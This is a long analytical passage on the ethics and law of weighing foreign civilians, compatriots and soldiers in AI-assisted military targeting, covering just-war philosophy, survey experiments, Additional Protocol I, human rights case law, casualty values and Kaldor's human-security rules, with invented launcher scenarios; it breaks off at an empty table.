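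McMahan argues that defenders may kill innocent bystanders as a side effect only if they prevent significantly more harm than they cause. Kasher and Yadlin had rejected the distinction between killing and letting die, arguing that a democratic state that lets its citizens die when it can and should protect them is in effect killing them. McMahan answers that by saying "should", they assume what they need to prove.

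The choice between the rocket-launcher systems can depend on these arguments. If each surviving launcher kills one civilian at home, version C kills eight more townspeople than version D but saves twenty more people at home. A designer who thinks killing is worse than failing to save could still choose C, because twenty is well above eight. If people at home have good shelters, C still kills eight more townspeople but saves only four more people at home. McMahan's rule then excludes C. Hurka's might too, depending on whether counting one compatriot's life as equal to two foreigners' lives gives it more than "somewhat more" weight.

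### Just causes and innocent people

McMahan thinks these permissions belong only to soldiers whose war is just. An unjust aim cannot outweigh the death of an innocent person, so soldiers pursuing such an aim may not kill civilians even as a side effect. He also holds that people become liable to attack through what they do, not by belonging to an army. A soldier defending her country against aggression has usually done nothing to lose her right to life, while a civilian who contributes significantly to an unjust war may be liable to some harm.

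Building McMahan's theory into a weapon would be dangerous. Nearly every army believes that its cause is just, so a setting that relaxed civilian protection for just wars would almost always be on. McMahan foresees this problem and wants the law to ban all intentional attacks on civilians and strictly limit killing them as a side effect, whichever side is right. His theory is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to work for a particular government.

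Seth Lazar defends the traditional distinction between civilians and soldiers without assuming that every soldier is guilty. According to Lazar (2017), the contemporary debate began with Walzer's attempt to justify that distinction in 1977. In his book *Sparing Civilians*, Lazar argues that killing innocent civilians is usually worse than killing innocent soldiers, partly because civilians are more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves. An attacker who kills a civilian also typically takes a greater risk of killing someone innocent, and Lazar thinks that taking this risk makes the killing worse.

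Lazar's point about risk bears on software that identifies targets. Suppose a system rates one man 60% likely to be a fighter and another 95% likely, and the army kills both. If both turn out to be innocent, killing the first was worse on his view, because the army had stronger reason to doubt that he was a fighter. A test that counted only mistaken killings would score the two the same.

Some philosophers doubt that soldiers may knowingly kill innocent civilians at all. The usual justification is the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm that someone foresees but does not intend. Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, argues that the doctrine cannot justify such killing, because people lose their right to life only by doing something morally relevant. But almost any war kills bystanders, so this position comes close to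 pacifism. Walzer's less drastic revision of the doctrine requires soldiers to try to avoid the harm and to accept risks in doing so.

### When a machine takes the risk

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued in 2010 that armies have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft. He reasoned that a commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal should not expose that person to lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. On this view, if a drone can do a justified job as well as a crewed aircraft, it is wrong to send a pilot. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his description of drones as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters away from their enemies.

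Paul Kahn objects that soldiers may injure one another only because they face a mutual risk, which a drone pilot does not. His argument would also condemn many older long-range weapons that most people accept, and it concerns enemy fighters more than civilians. Jai Galliott objects, in Hall's summary, that drone warfare violates proportionality. If that is true of a particular campaign, Strawser's duty does not apply to it, since he requires that the safer means also be just.

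Now suppose the army can send ground robots into the apartment building, losing two robots and killing one resident. It no longer has any reason to shell the building to protect its soldiers. The denominator of Luban's ratio is zero, so soldiers' safety cannot justify any extra risk to the residents. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking also favours sending the robots, unless that would endanger Israeli citizens or other troops. They accept that a state should bear costs that don't endanger its soldiers, such as the loss of a robot. People who disagree about sending infantry should therefore agree about sending robots.

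The excuse can still apply if the robots are scarce and soldiers will need them soon, or if troops nearby are under fire and cannot wait. It also applies when AI only advises people who still do the fighting, such as the crew of a piloted aircraft. In each case the army should be able to say which people the extra force protects.

Rules written for infantry could accidentally extend the excuse of self-defence to robots. American rules of engagement preserve a commander's right to defend the unit. If a programmer copied that right into a robot with no soldiers nearby to protect, the robot might shoot a frightened resident to save itself. It could instead wait until it is sure, or move close enough to see who is there. Margalit and Walzer ask infantry to do the same at the risk of their lives.

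If the robot instead recognises people badly, and three residents die when the army sends it, using it rather than infantry spares two soldiers but kills two more residents. The choice of machine then itself transfers risk from soldiers to residents, with one more resident killed for each soldier spared.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that autonomous weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and at as little risk as technology allows. They consider the objection that robots unfairly leave civilians to bear all the remaining risk, and compare the civilians to villagers below a new dam. The dam could burst, but if it makes drowning less likely overall, the villagers are better off. On this view, it is acceptable for soldiers' risk to fall to zero while civilians' risk falls by less, if no more equal arrangement is available.

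Whether the robot meets the first condition depends on how the human force would have fought. The robot that kills three residents does better than artillery, which kills six, but worse than infantry, who kill one. An army that usually shells could meet the condition easily. Simpson and Müller reject the view that soldiers may put civilians at greater risk to reduce their own, so they should probably compare the robot with infantry who take the risks they ought to take.

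The alternative to a war fought with robots may also be no war. Luban thinks President Clinton would not have intervened in Kosovo if it had required ground troops, because the American public would not have accepted the casualties. If robots let a government start a war it would otherwise have avoided, comparing them with human soldiers understates the risk they add. Civilians rescued by an intervention may still be better off, but those attacked by an aggressor would have been safer without the war.

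## What surveys show about the lives people would trade

Luban's remark that the American public would not have accepted the casualties of a ground war in Kosovo is a claim about public opinion. Researchers can test such claims, mostly with survey experiments. Respondents read a short story about a war and then choose a course of action. The researchers vary some of the story's details at random, so if people who read different versions answer differently, the changed details are probably the reason.

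### Twenty thousand soldiers or a city

In August 1945, 85% of Americans polled approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. By 2015, only 46% called it the right thing to do. But respondents in these polls did not have to choose between the bomb and an invasion. Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed that choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, using an imaginary modern war.

In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a fictional news story in which Iran has attacked a US warship and Congress has declared war. The president can either march on Tehran, losing an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange between the two researchers and their critics, reports that 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion, and 67% preferred conventional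 bombing that would kill the same number. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), a majority (60%) would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million people. That figure measures approval, not preference, so it doesn't show that support rose with the death toll.

In these scenarios, five or a hundred foreign civilians die for each soldier saved, whereas Luban's upper limit is one. Bombing a city to terrify its government is also a deliberate attack on civilians, which even a state-first specification would rule out.

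Many respondents seem to have cared about more than saving soldiers. A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike thought that the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that deep hatred of Iran might explain the support for killing two million people. If so, the answers partly measure feelings about Iran, and a designer couldn't apply them to another war.

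Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question from the study with variations. They concluded that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians and that a majority would probably oppose doing so in a real war. More than 80% of their respondents said that civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university. The two sets of results are compatible because people can sincerely hold a rule and still abandon it when a scenario weighs it against the lives of 20,000 soldiers. Sagan calls public support for the rule "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

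Sagan and Valentino's *Weighing Lives in War* (2020) covers a case closer to those lawful targeting software would handle, because the civilians die as a side effect. Its respondents considered a fictional American operation in Afghanistan and were significantly more willing to accept the deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones. As a group, they did not share Margalit and Walzer's view that an army owes the same care to everyone's civilians.

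### Separating the reasons

Asking people to choose between soldiers and a city does not show how much each consideration matters to them. Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021), tried to separate three kinds of reason. People who reasoned purely instrumentally would care only about victory and American losses. People who reasoned morally in McMahan's way would mind civilian deaths less if the civilians were helping to fight an unjust war. People whose preferences matched the law would want to avoid civilian targets and civilian deaths, whatever the civilians had done and whoever had started the war.

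In August 2017, 3,000 American adults read that US troops had invaded a fictional country, Esor, whose government harboured terrorists. One group also read that the terrorists were about to attack the United States, another that they posed no known threat, and a third read neither. Everyone then chose one option from each of five pairs of air attacks and five pairs of overall war strategies, with details that varied at random.

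| Change in the option | Effect on the chance that respondents chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Air attacks** | |
| About 2,000 civilian deaths, not 0–2 | −31 |
| Crucial contribution to victory, not an insignificant one | +20 |
| Target is a military commander, not a civilian member of government | +8 |
| Civilians at risk make a vital contribution to the war, not none | No clear effect |
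| **War strategies** | |
| 200,000 US military casualties, not 200 | −33 |
| 20,000 US military casualties, not 200 | About −20 |
| 3,000,000 foreign civilian casualties, not 3,000 | About −20 |
| 80% chance of success, not 40% | +13 |
| Yearly cost of 36% of national income, not 1% | −8 |

Civilian deaths mattered most in the air attacks, which put no American soldiers at risk. The combined effects suggest that respondents would usually prefer a nearly useless strike that killed almost nobody to a crucial one that killed 2,000 people. They mostly ignored what the civilians had contributed to the war. An imminent threat made them support the invasion more, but it didn't change how much civilian deaths counted. Both results are closer to the law than to McMahan's view. Few respondents can have been applying the law consciously, since only 7% claimed to know a lot about what it demands. They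 also showed no clear sign of following the rule of proportionality, because civilian deaths put them off about as much when a strike was militarily valuable as when it wasn't.

The results changed when American soldiers' lives were at stake. Three million foreign civilian casualties reduced support for a strategy about as much as 20,000 American military casualties, or roughly 150 foreign civilians per soldier. Building this ratio into software would be dangerous because, in the apartment building example, it would let the army kill up to 300 more residents to spare two soldiers.

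The number also depends partly on the questionnaire. Dill and Schubiger set the civilian scale fifteen times higher than the military one, to match past American wars. If respondents reacted mainly to whether a figure looked high or low beside the alternatives, a different scale would have produced a different ratio. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Americans put their own soldiers well ahead of foreign civilians than it is of the size of the gap.

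Averages also hide disagreement. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (PsyPost, 2026) describes research in which right-leaning people tolerated more civilian deaths. The researchers traced the gap mainly to different levels of concern about harm to individuals, rather than to group loyalty. Someone who accepts a high death toll abroad may therefore be less troubled by people getting hurt, and not necessarily be putting the state first.

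### When a machine does the killing

General polls on autonomous weapons find wide opposition. In December 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries whether they supported using them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had already found that support for autonomous weapons grows when respondents read that they work better than the alternatives or protect American troops. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had steered people towards practical benefits without mentioning any moral concerns or unwanted side effects. In her view, the experiment measured when people will set their morals aside if an expert invites them to. Horowitz replied in Duck of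 Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that opposition would have looked much firmer if those benefits had made no difference. Both seem right, because a government that wants autonomous weapons will certainly mention the troops, and it is useful to know that doing so raises support, but the answers don't show what people would conclude after hearing the other side.

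*Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment that instead varied the danger to civilians. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander could strike a suspected training camp with either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or an autonomous drone that picks its own. Both options kept the troops safe. Only 7% of respondents given no information about errors chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when respondents read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and rose another tenfold when they read that the autonomous drone was modestly less likely to do so. This implies support of roughly 13% and then 60%. A bigger safety advantage increased support only a little more.

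Much of the initial aversion may therefore come from a belief that autonomous drones are less accurate. A separate sample of 300 Americans, given no figures, put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the aversion, because people who thought the risks were equal still tended to want a human pilot. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

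Accuracy also affects opinion outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks changed opinion in similar ways in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect.

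The broadest recent survey found less hostility to military AI than the Ipsos poll might suggest. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Finland and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated least appropriate in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. Support for the six uses depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society. The descriptions didn't include how many civilians might die, so the answers don't show how people would trade lives.

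Soldiers have more at stake than civilians, since autonomous weapons could spare them some risks. Yet in an older American survey described in Good Authority, serving members of the military and veterans opposed these weapons even more than civilians did. The families of people on active duty were more supportive than the service members. The argument that these weapons protect troops may therefore be less persuasive to troops than to the public.

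### What the answers can tell a designer

These experiments are good evidence of what the public would tolerate and which facts change people's minds. A ministry could learn from them that voters will probably forgive a robot more readily if it spares civilians, and could use them to word press releases. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2015) warns that the framing of polls about military robots can bias their results, for instance when they ask only about specific applications.

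People's answers may also change once a weapon is in use. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of attitudes to autonomous weapons depends on moral conviction and on whether people object to the weapons themselves or to their results. People who object to the results can lose that objection when the software improves.

These survey results don't settle what is right. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) treats legitimacy as a belief that researchers can measure without deciding whether it is correct. Sagan found that most of his respondents would approve of destroying an Iranian city, yet he then proposed that the United States never target civilian populations with nuclear weapons.

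The samples also leave out most of the people the weapons would endanger. No Iranian civilians took part in the Iran experiment, and Esor is fictional, so it has no civilians to survey. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey the public in any active war zone, including Ukraine. People in danger might accept more risk than the respondents did, or less. Some might accept considerable danger from an army that was freeing them but reject a much smaller danger from one that was passing through. Attitudes formed in peacetime may also change in war. Dill's *Law and Survival in Israel and Palestine* reports that the legality of force affects public support for it in other countries but not in those two societies.

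### Whether voters should set the weights

If voters don't decide how much a foreign civilian counts in a defence system, unelected officials, officers or contractors' engineers will. Voters pay for wars, and their relatives fight in them. A government that gave foreign lives much more weight than its voters do might also lose the next election, and its successor could change that weight.

Suppose a democracy builds the launcher system to use the weights its voters give to different people's lives. With good shelters at home, version C would kill eight more townspeople than version D and save four more compatriots. If voters favoured civilians at home as strongly as the Esor respondents favoured soldiers, those eight townspeople would together count for about a twentieth of one compatriot, and C would score much better than D.

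Bazargan-Forward (2018), in *Weighing Lives in War*, a philosophical article that shares its main title with Sagan and Valentino's, gives a reason to accept some discount. Citizens vest their right of self-defence in their military, which may therefore give their lives more weight than those of enemy civilians. The argument applies only to just wars and supports only a partial discount. Citizens can hand over only the rights they have, so the size of the discount depends on how much harm a person may do to bystanders in self-defence, and majority support in a poll cannot increase it.

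The other side can use the example of a town that votes to build an incinerator whose smoke drifts over the next valley. The vote may be fair among the townspeople, but it gives the people in the valley no reason to put up with the smoke. Foreign civilians are in the same position when it comes to another country's strike software, and they stand to lose much more.

American voters may accept part of this objection. Schubiger, Myers and Dill found that Americans believe on principle that using force on behalf of others requires those people's consent (Blavatnik School of Government, *How local consent affects US support military interventions*). It would be odd to require consent from villagers whom an army is rescuing but give no say to villagers whom it endangers. Still, consent cannot settle the question alone, because strictly requiring it from enemy civilians would let an aggressor's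 population veto its victim's defence.

A more workable division would let voters decide which burdens to bear themselves, such as paying for more interceptors or losing more robots, while a fixed limit protected outsiders from the majority, much as a constitution protects minorities. Somebody must still choose that limit, but voters' own answers could support a firm one, because most Americans reject attacks on civilians when asked about the rule and accept them when given a description of the war with Iran. A government could also ask its voters what limits they would want in an enemy's targeting software if they lived next to the target.

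## What the law of war, human rights law and rules of engagement already decide

The law of war already limits the harm an attacking country may do to foreign civilians, whatever its voters think of them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states this limit in the most detail. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined it. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as binding, still holds these three states to similar duties of proportionality and precaution.

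### What an attacker may count as an advantage

Under the proportionality rule in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, only a "concrete and direct military advantage" can justify civilian harm. This excludes vague or distant benefits, such as a government's hope that a strike will help it in negotiations. The same article bans attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, so an army cannot count a frightened population as a military advantage. Even a specification that puts the state first can therefore lawfully weigh only some of the state's interests against civilian lives.

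Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared when they joined the treaty that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not part by part. On this reading, bombing a useless bridge can have military value if it draws enemy troops away from the real crossing. Software that scored each strike separately would miss that value, but if it credited each strike with winning the war, almost any death toll would look acceptable.

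Lawyers disagree about whether the safety of the attacker's own soldiers counts as a military advantage. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how the law applies to cyber warfare, declined to count it in a case they discussed. They would consider it only when asking which precautions are feasible. On this view, the army in the apartment building example could not weigh the lives of two soldiers saved against the deaths of six residents, but it could cite the danger to infantry to explain why it did not send them in. A programmer who included soldiers' lives in the formula for military advantage would be taking the minority view, perhaps without knowing it.

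### Why "excessive" has no number

Article 51 requires armies to weigh expected civilian deaths against military gain, but no unit measures both. Suppose an army expects a strike to kill ten civilians. Many military lawyers would probably accept the strike if the target is a bridge that an armoured division will cross tonight on its way to a city, but hardly any would if the target is one sentry. The bridge also loses most of its military value once the division has crossed, so a strike that would have been lawful before the crossing could be unlawful afterwards.

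Two former members of the military could easily disagree about the bridge. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by veterans, acknowledges that people balance humanitarian and military concerns according to their own perspective. An engineer can build software that estimates deaths, or that flags strikes similar to ones that lawyers have rejected. But if the software contains a number for "excessive", the engineer or the ministry chose it, because the treaty does not give one.

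The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction that a later version has replaced, separated estimating damage from judging proportionality. It told commanders to use its damage estimates along with their rules of engagement and guidance from their superiors when they evaluated proportionality, so the estimates informed their judgement but did not replace it.

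The legal test also concerns the harm an attacker expects, which can differ greatly from the harm that follows. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State (ISIS) had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reported in 2021 that the general who approved the strike did not know they were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. According to the article, the protocol would not have made this strike illegal. That may be right about proportionality, but whether the planners took all feasible precautions to find out who was in the building is a separate legal question. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days.

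### What precautions require

An attacker must try to minimise civilian harm even when the harm would not be excessive. Article 57 requires attackers to check targets, to choose weapons and methods with care and, unless circumstances do not permit it, to warn civilians effectively. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

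The last of these duties is a person-first rule, but it applies only when the attacker loses little or no military advantage by following it. Version D of the launcher system kills fewer townspeople than version C but leaves twenty more launchers intact. Because the two versions do not offer similar military advantages, the law probably does not oblige the army to buy D. It might oblige an army that owns both to use D's slower method on any launcher that is not about to move or fire. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, reads official principles for military AI as treating compliance with the law as necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

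Much depends on what "feasible" means. Human Rights Watch cites a related weapons treaty that defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. The ICRC (2021) describes Article 57 as a compromise between humanitarian and military concerns. In its online casebook, the ICRC lists factors that may affect feasibility, including the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons and the protection of the attacker's own forces. It adds that the extra protection for those forces should be in proportion to the extra risk for civilians. This resembles Luban's risk transfer ratio, except that the law does not set the limit at one. The ICRC also concedes in the casebook that the meaning of "feasible" remains controversial.

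A speaker at an International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) roundtable said the duty to take a precaution falls on people who have the authority and the practical ability to take it. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only above a given level of command. The speaker rejected that limit because a soldier on the ground may be the only person able to check the target. AI moves some of this practical ability to people who take no part in the attack. An engineer who decides whether the screen shows the age of the latest photograph may prevent more mistakes than the officer reading the screen. But Article 57 places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which an engineer normally does not do, so the army has to ask for the photograph's age to be shown.

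### Time pressure of an army's own making

Human Rights Watch argues that an army that buys a faster system and then has no time to check its targets cannot say that checking was not feasible, because a force should not be able to create the time pressure that it then uses as an excuse. It supports this with legal scholarship but cites no court ruling. The treaty's wording supports the argument, since the duty to take precautions covers the choice of methods, and a fast targeting process is a method. However, feasibility includes military considerations, and speed often has military value.

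The answer should probably depend on who set the deadline. If a launcher fires and drives away within ten minutes, the enemy has set it, and an army with a slower system would miss. If software nominates 100 buildings a day and ten reviewers work eight hours each, they have 48 minutes per building. An upgrade that raises the number to 1,000 leaves them less than five minutes, though most of the buildings will still be there next week. The army could hire more reviewers or attack fewer buildings, so Human Rights Watch's argument seems convincing here.

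A commander might reply that leaving 900 targets for later gives the enemy time to use them. That could justify rushing the review of a few, such as a depot about to supply an attack, but not the whole list. A designer could make the software record when and why each opportunity will end and, if the target can wait, hold back a recommendation until the review is complete.

### The standard for police

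Human rights law presumes that the state may not kill anyone, including a suspect. Officials may use lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life, or "absolutely necessary" in the wording of Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. This standard governs police and border guards, and therefore much of the AI that helps them decide whom to stop or treat as dangerous.

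In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), believing the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The suspects were unarmed, and their car contained no bomb. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them, and it did not fault them for acting on it. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, because the authorities had not stopped the suspects at the border and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

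The reasoning would apply readily to software. If a system identifies a man as carrying a bomb with unjustified confidence, the officers who shoot him may be blameless while the state is still responsible. To meet this standard, a designer would have to make the system show officers how uncertain an identification is, and the police would have to plan an arrest that still works if the identification is wrong.

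*Isayeva v Russia* (2005) applied the same standard to a military operation much more like war. In February 2000, Russian aircraft dropped large unguided bombs on Katyr-Yurt, a village in Chechnya that rebel fighters had entered. Zara Isayeva's son and three nieces died as the family tried to leave. The court accepted that Russia might need military aircraft against the rebels, but held that the main aim of the operation should have been to protect lives from unlawful violence. It found that Russia had violated the right to life.

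Before *Isayeva*, most lawyers assumed that in an armed conflict the law of war would decide whether a killing violated human rights. The court instead judged the bombing by the peacetime standard, partly because Russia had declared no state of emergency in Chechnya. The court has been less consistent about fighting abroad. In 2021 it held that the convention did not cover the active fighting in Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, but in 2025 it held that the convention did cover Russian attacks in Ukraine. Foreign civilians therefore have a weaker claim to the peacetime standard than a state's own residents, and many states do not belong to the convention.

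Human rights law also limits the personal data that security software may collect and use. Human Rights Watch points out that collecting such data must be necessary and proportionate and must serve a specific legitimate aim, and it argues that armed forces must not use data repurposed outside that aim. If a city installs cameras to guide people to shelters, its security service cannot simply use the same footage to follow a dissident. In this area, human rights law does more to put the person ahead of the state than the law of war does for a villager who lives near a launcher.

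### Orders and the casualty value

Soldiers can't easily apply the word "excessive" during an operation, so armed forces turn the law into orders. The treaty requires an attacker to verify the target, and rules of engagement can specify which sensors must confirm it and how recently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told regional commands to set procedures for identifying targets and to keep a list of places forces should not strike. Their method for estimating damage had five levels, from a quick initial check to a casualty analysis.

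The non-combatant casualty value, which belongs to this set of orders, is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must ask a higher authority before striking. If the value is five, the local commander may decide on a strike expected to kill four civilians, but a strike expected to kill seven needs approval from higher up, possibly from the president. The value does not settle whether a strike is lawful, because that also depends on the target: four deaths may be excessive for a lone sentry, while seven may not be for the bridge.

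The number began partly as a way to let commanders fire, though it looks like a protection for bystanders. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer, told Defense Daily that on the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. A military lawyer blocked the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. A few months later, the US command for the region held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten explained that if the number was six and four people were present, the general could strike and the lawyers would have to stand down.

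The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. Against ISIS it was zero for most targets until the end of 2016, but could be higher for very important ones. Gersten recalled phoning General Lloyd Austin at night for permission to go up to 15, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". The limit may only have delayed strikes, or it may also have prevented some deaths that the approval rate does not show, because officers avoided waking a general for strikes they could not defend.

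US doctrine no longer includes the value. A Pentagon spokesman said in 2021 that the department had stopped using it in 2018 because it had found it neither effective nor useful. Articles of War's *Beyond Compliance Symposium* (2024) sets out a later Pentagon instruction's definition of civilian harm mitigation, which also contains no numerical threshold. Commanders could still include a threshold in the classified rules for a particular campaign.

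Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, argued that lower values lead to fewer civilian deaths and that the number makes commanders think about people they cannot see. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, doubted that it meant much when nobody checked the forecasts against actual deaths. Both could be right, since an inaccurate number may still make people stop and think. The value would be easy to program, but it is a rule about who decides on a strike. Software that automatically approved every strike with an estimate below the value would be using it as a permitted number of civilian deaths.

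### Kaldor's reversed rules

The law of war lets an army kill civilians as a side effect if the military aim is important enough. Mary Kaldor, a scholar of war at the London School of Economics, and her co-author Rangelov propose the reverse in *Human Security in Future Military Operations*. Under their proposal, soldiers may kill combatants only if this is necessary to protect civilians, and an army would treat enemy deaths as a harm rather than a measure of success.

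Kaldor proposes a stricter rule in her policy brief on NATO. Soldiers should preferably arrest an enemy. They may sometimes attack him, but "only if it involves no collateral damage and does not provoke counterattacks". Her model is Northern Ireland after 1974, where the British army supported the civil authorities and could not bomb the IRA because the people living there were British citizens. She would extend this treatment to everyone, since she holds that the security of Afghans or Chinese matters as much as that of Americans or Europeans.

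Kaldor distinguishes her proposal from counterinsurgency, in which armies protect a population to defeat an enemy. The two might look the same for months, but once guarding a village no longer helped to win the war, a counterinsurgency force could leave, while Kaldor's force would have to stay.

Suppose a government is fighting an armed group on its own territory, and software locates the man who plans the group's rocket attacks. Troops could reach him at some risk. The table applies each set of rules separately, although a real government might have to obey several at once.

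| Rules | He is asleep at home, and a bomb would also kill three neighbours | He is alone on a country road | He is about to fire a rocket at a town, and a strike would also kill three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Lawful only if three deaths are not excessive and no less harmful method is feasible | Lawful | Probably lawful if the rocket threatens many people |
| Rules of engagement with a casualty value of zero | The local commander must ask a higher authority | The local commander may approve | The local commander must ask, unless other orders allow immediate defence |
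| Human rights law | Unlawful, since police could try to arrest him | Police must try to arrest him, and may shoot only to protect life | Possibly lawful, if nothing less would stop him and the planning was careful |
| Kaldor's policy brief | Forbidden | Arrest him if possible, and kill him only if civilians' safety requires it | Forbidden, because neighbours would die |

If the target drives down a country road every morning, the law of war may also require the army to wait and attack him there, because it would gain a similar advantage without killing his neighbours.

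Kaldor's two formulations give different answers about the rocket. If the rocket would kill ten people in the town, the strike protects civilians, so the rule she proposes with Rangelov seems to allow it. The policy brief forbids the strike, even though seven more people would die without it. Such an absolute ban on harming bystanders is stricter than human rights law. In 2002, Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre to end a mass hostage-taking, and more than 120 hostages died. In *Finogenov v Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas but condemned the poor planning of the rescue.

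### Attackers who hide and armies that invade

If soldiers may never harm a bystander, an armed group can protect its launchers by keeping a family next to each one. David Deptula, a retired air force general, made this objection to the casualty value of zero. He also argued that the resulting delay gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities, which is a reason to loosen the rule in order to protect persons. Additional Protocol I forbids fighters to use civilians as shields, but attackers keep their own duties when fighters do so. The launcher remains a lawful target, and the family still counts in the proportionality assessment.

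Kaldor answers that bombing such groups often strengthens them. She argues that continued attacks on the Taliban provoked the Afghan insurgency, which did not develop until after 2006, and that the Taliban's counterattacks killed civilians too. In Baghdad in 2007–08, by contrast, General David Petraeus negotiated hundreds of local agreements and violence fell dramatically. But thousands of extra American troops were also fighting in Iraq at the time, so the agreements may not fully explain the fall. Her answer is much better for places that a government already controls, such as Northern Ireland, which had courts, police and a large British garrison. In Mosul under ISIS, nobody could have arrested a rocket planner without first fighting their way into the city.

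An invading army may advance along an empty road and promise to spare everyone who does not resist. It threatens the state, but it is less clear that killing its soldiers is necessary to protect civilians. Kaldor cannot dismiss such wars as a thing of the past, because she and Cooper, in *Ukraine, Russia and new wars*, classify Russia's war in Ukraine as formally a conventional war over territory.

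Kaldor replies that people need defending against aggression itself. In *Russia-Ukraine*, she argues that invaders can no longer force a population to do what they want, though they can cause lasting violence and disorder. She wants democracies to organise their forces in "defensive and non-escalatory ways" that deter and prevent invasions. Her policy brief revisits proposals from the 1980s for defending territory in depth, with fewer bombers and fewer massed tanks. She and Rangelov expect that conflicts could become less intense even if only some states adopted her rules.

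This reply lets defenders shoot at the advancing column, much as the law of war does. It also counts protecting a country from conquest as part of protecting its civilians, so the reversed rule is less hostile to the state than it first appears. The reply still leaves a problem with weapons that an enemy fires from its own towns. Every version of the launcher system kills some townspeople, even D, so the policy brief would forbid all four. If good shelters limit deaths at home to one for every five surviving launchers, a hundred intact launchers would kill 20 people there, while using D would lead to 12 deaths across both sides. The ban would save lives overall only if shelters and interceptors cut deaths at home to less than one for every fifteen surviving launchers.

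## How a priority becomes an objective, a limit or a test score

A programmer could write Kaldor's ban on harming bystanders in one line of code, and Luban's ratio or Kasher and Yadlin's ranking in a few more. But two programmers can code the same priority differently, and their software may then protect different people.

Suppose an enemy launcher stands in a foreign village. If it survives, its rockets will kill 20 civilians in the state's own towns. The army has four options for dealing with the launcher, labelled A to D below. They are separate from the four versions of the targeting system. The figures are invented, and the death counts are averages that exclude the launcher's crew.

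| Option | Chance of destroying the launcher | Civilian deaths at home | Foreign civilian deaths | Soldiers' deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike now | 90% | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| B: strike later | 70% | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C: send a raid | 80% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D: do nothing | 0% | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Expected deaths at home depend on the chance of success. Striking now leaves a 10% chance that the rockets kill 20 people, or two deaths on average. The best option depends on whose deaths the army counts.

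| Whose deaths count | A | B | C | D | Fewest deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
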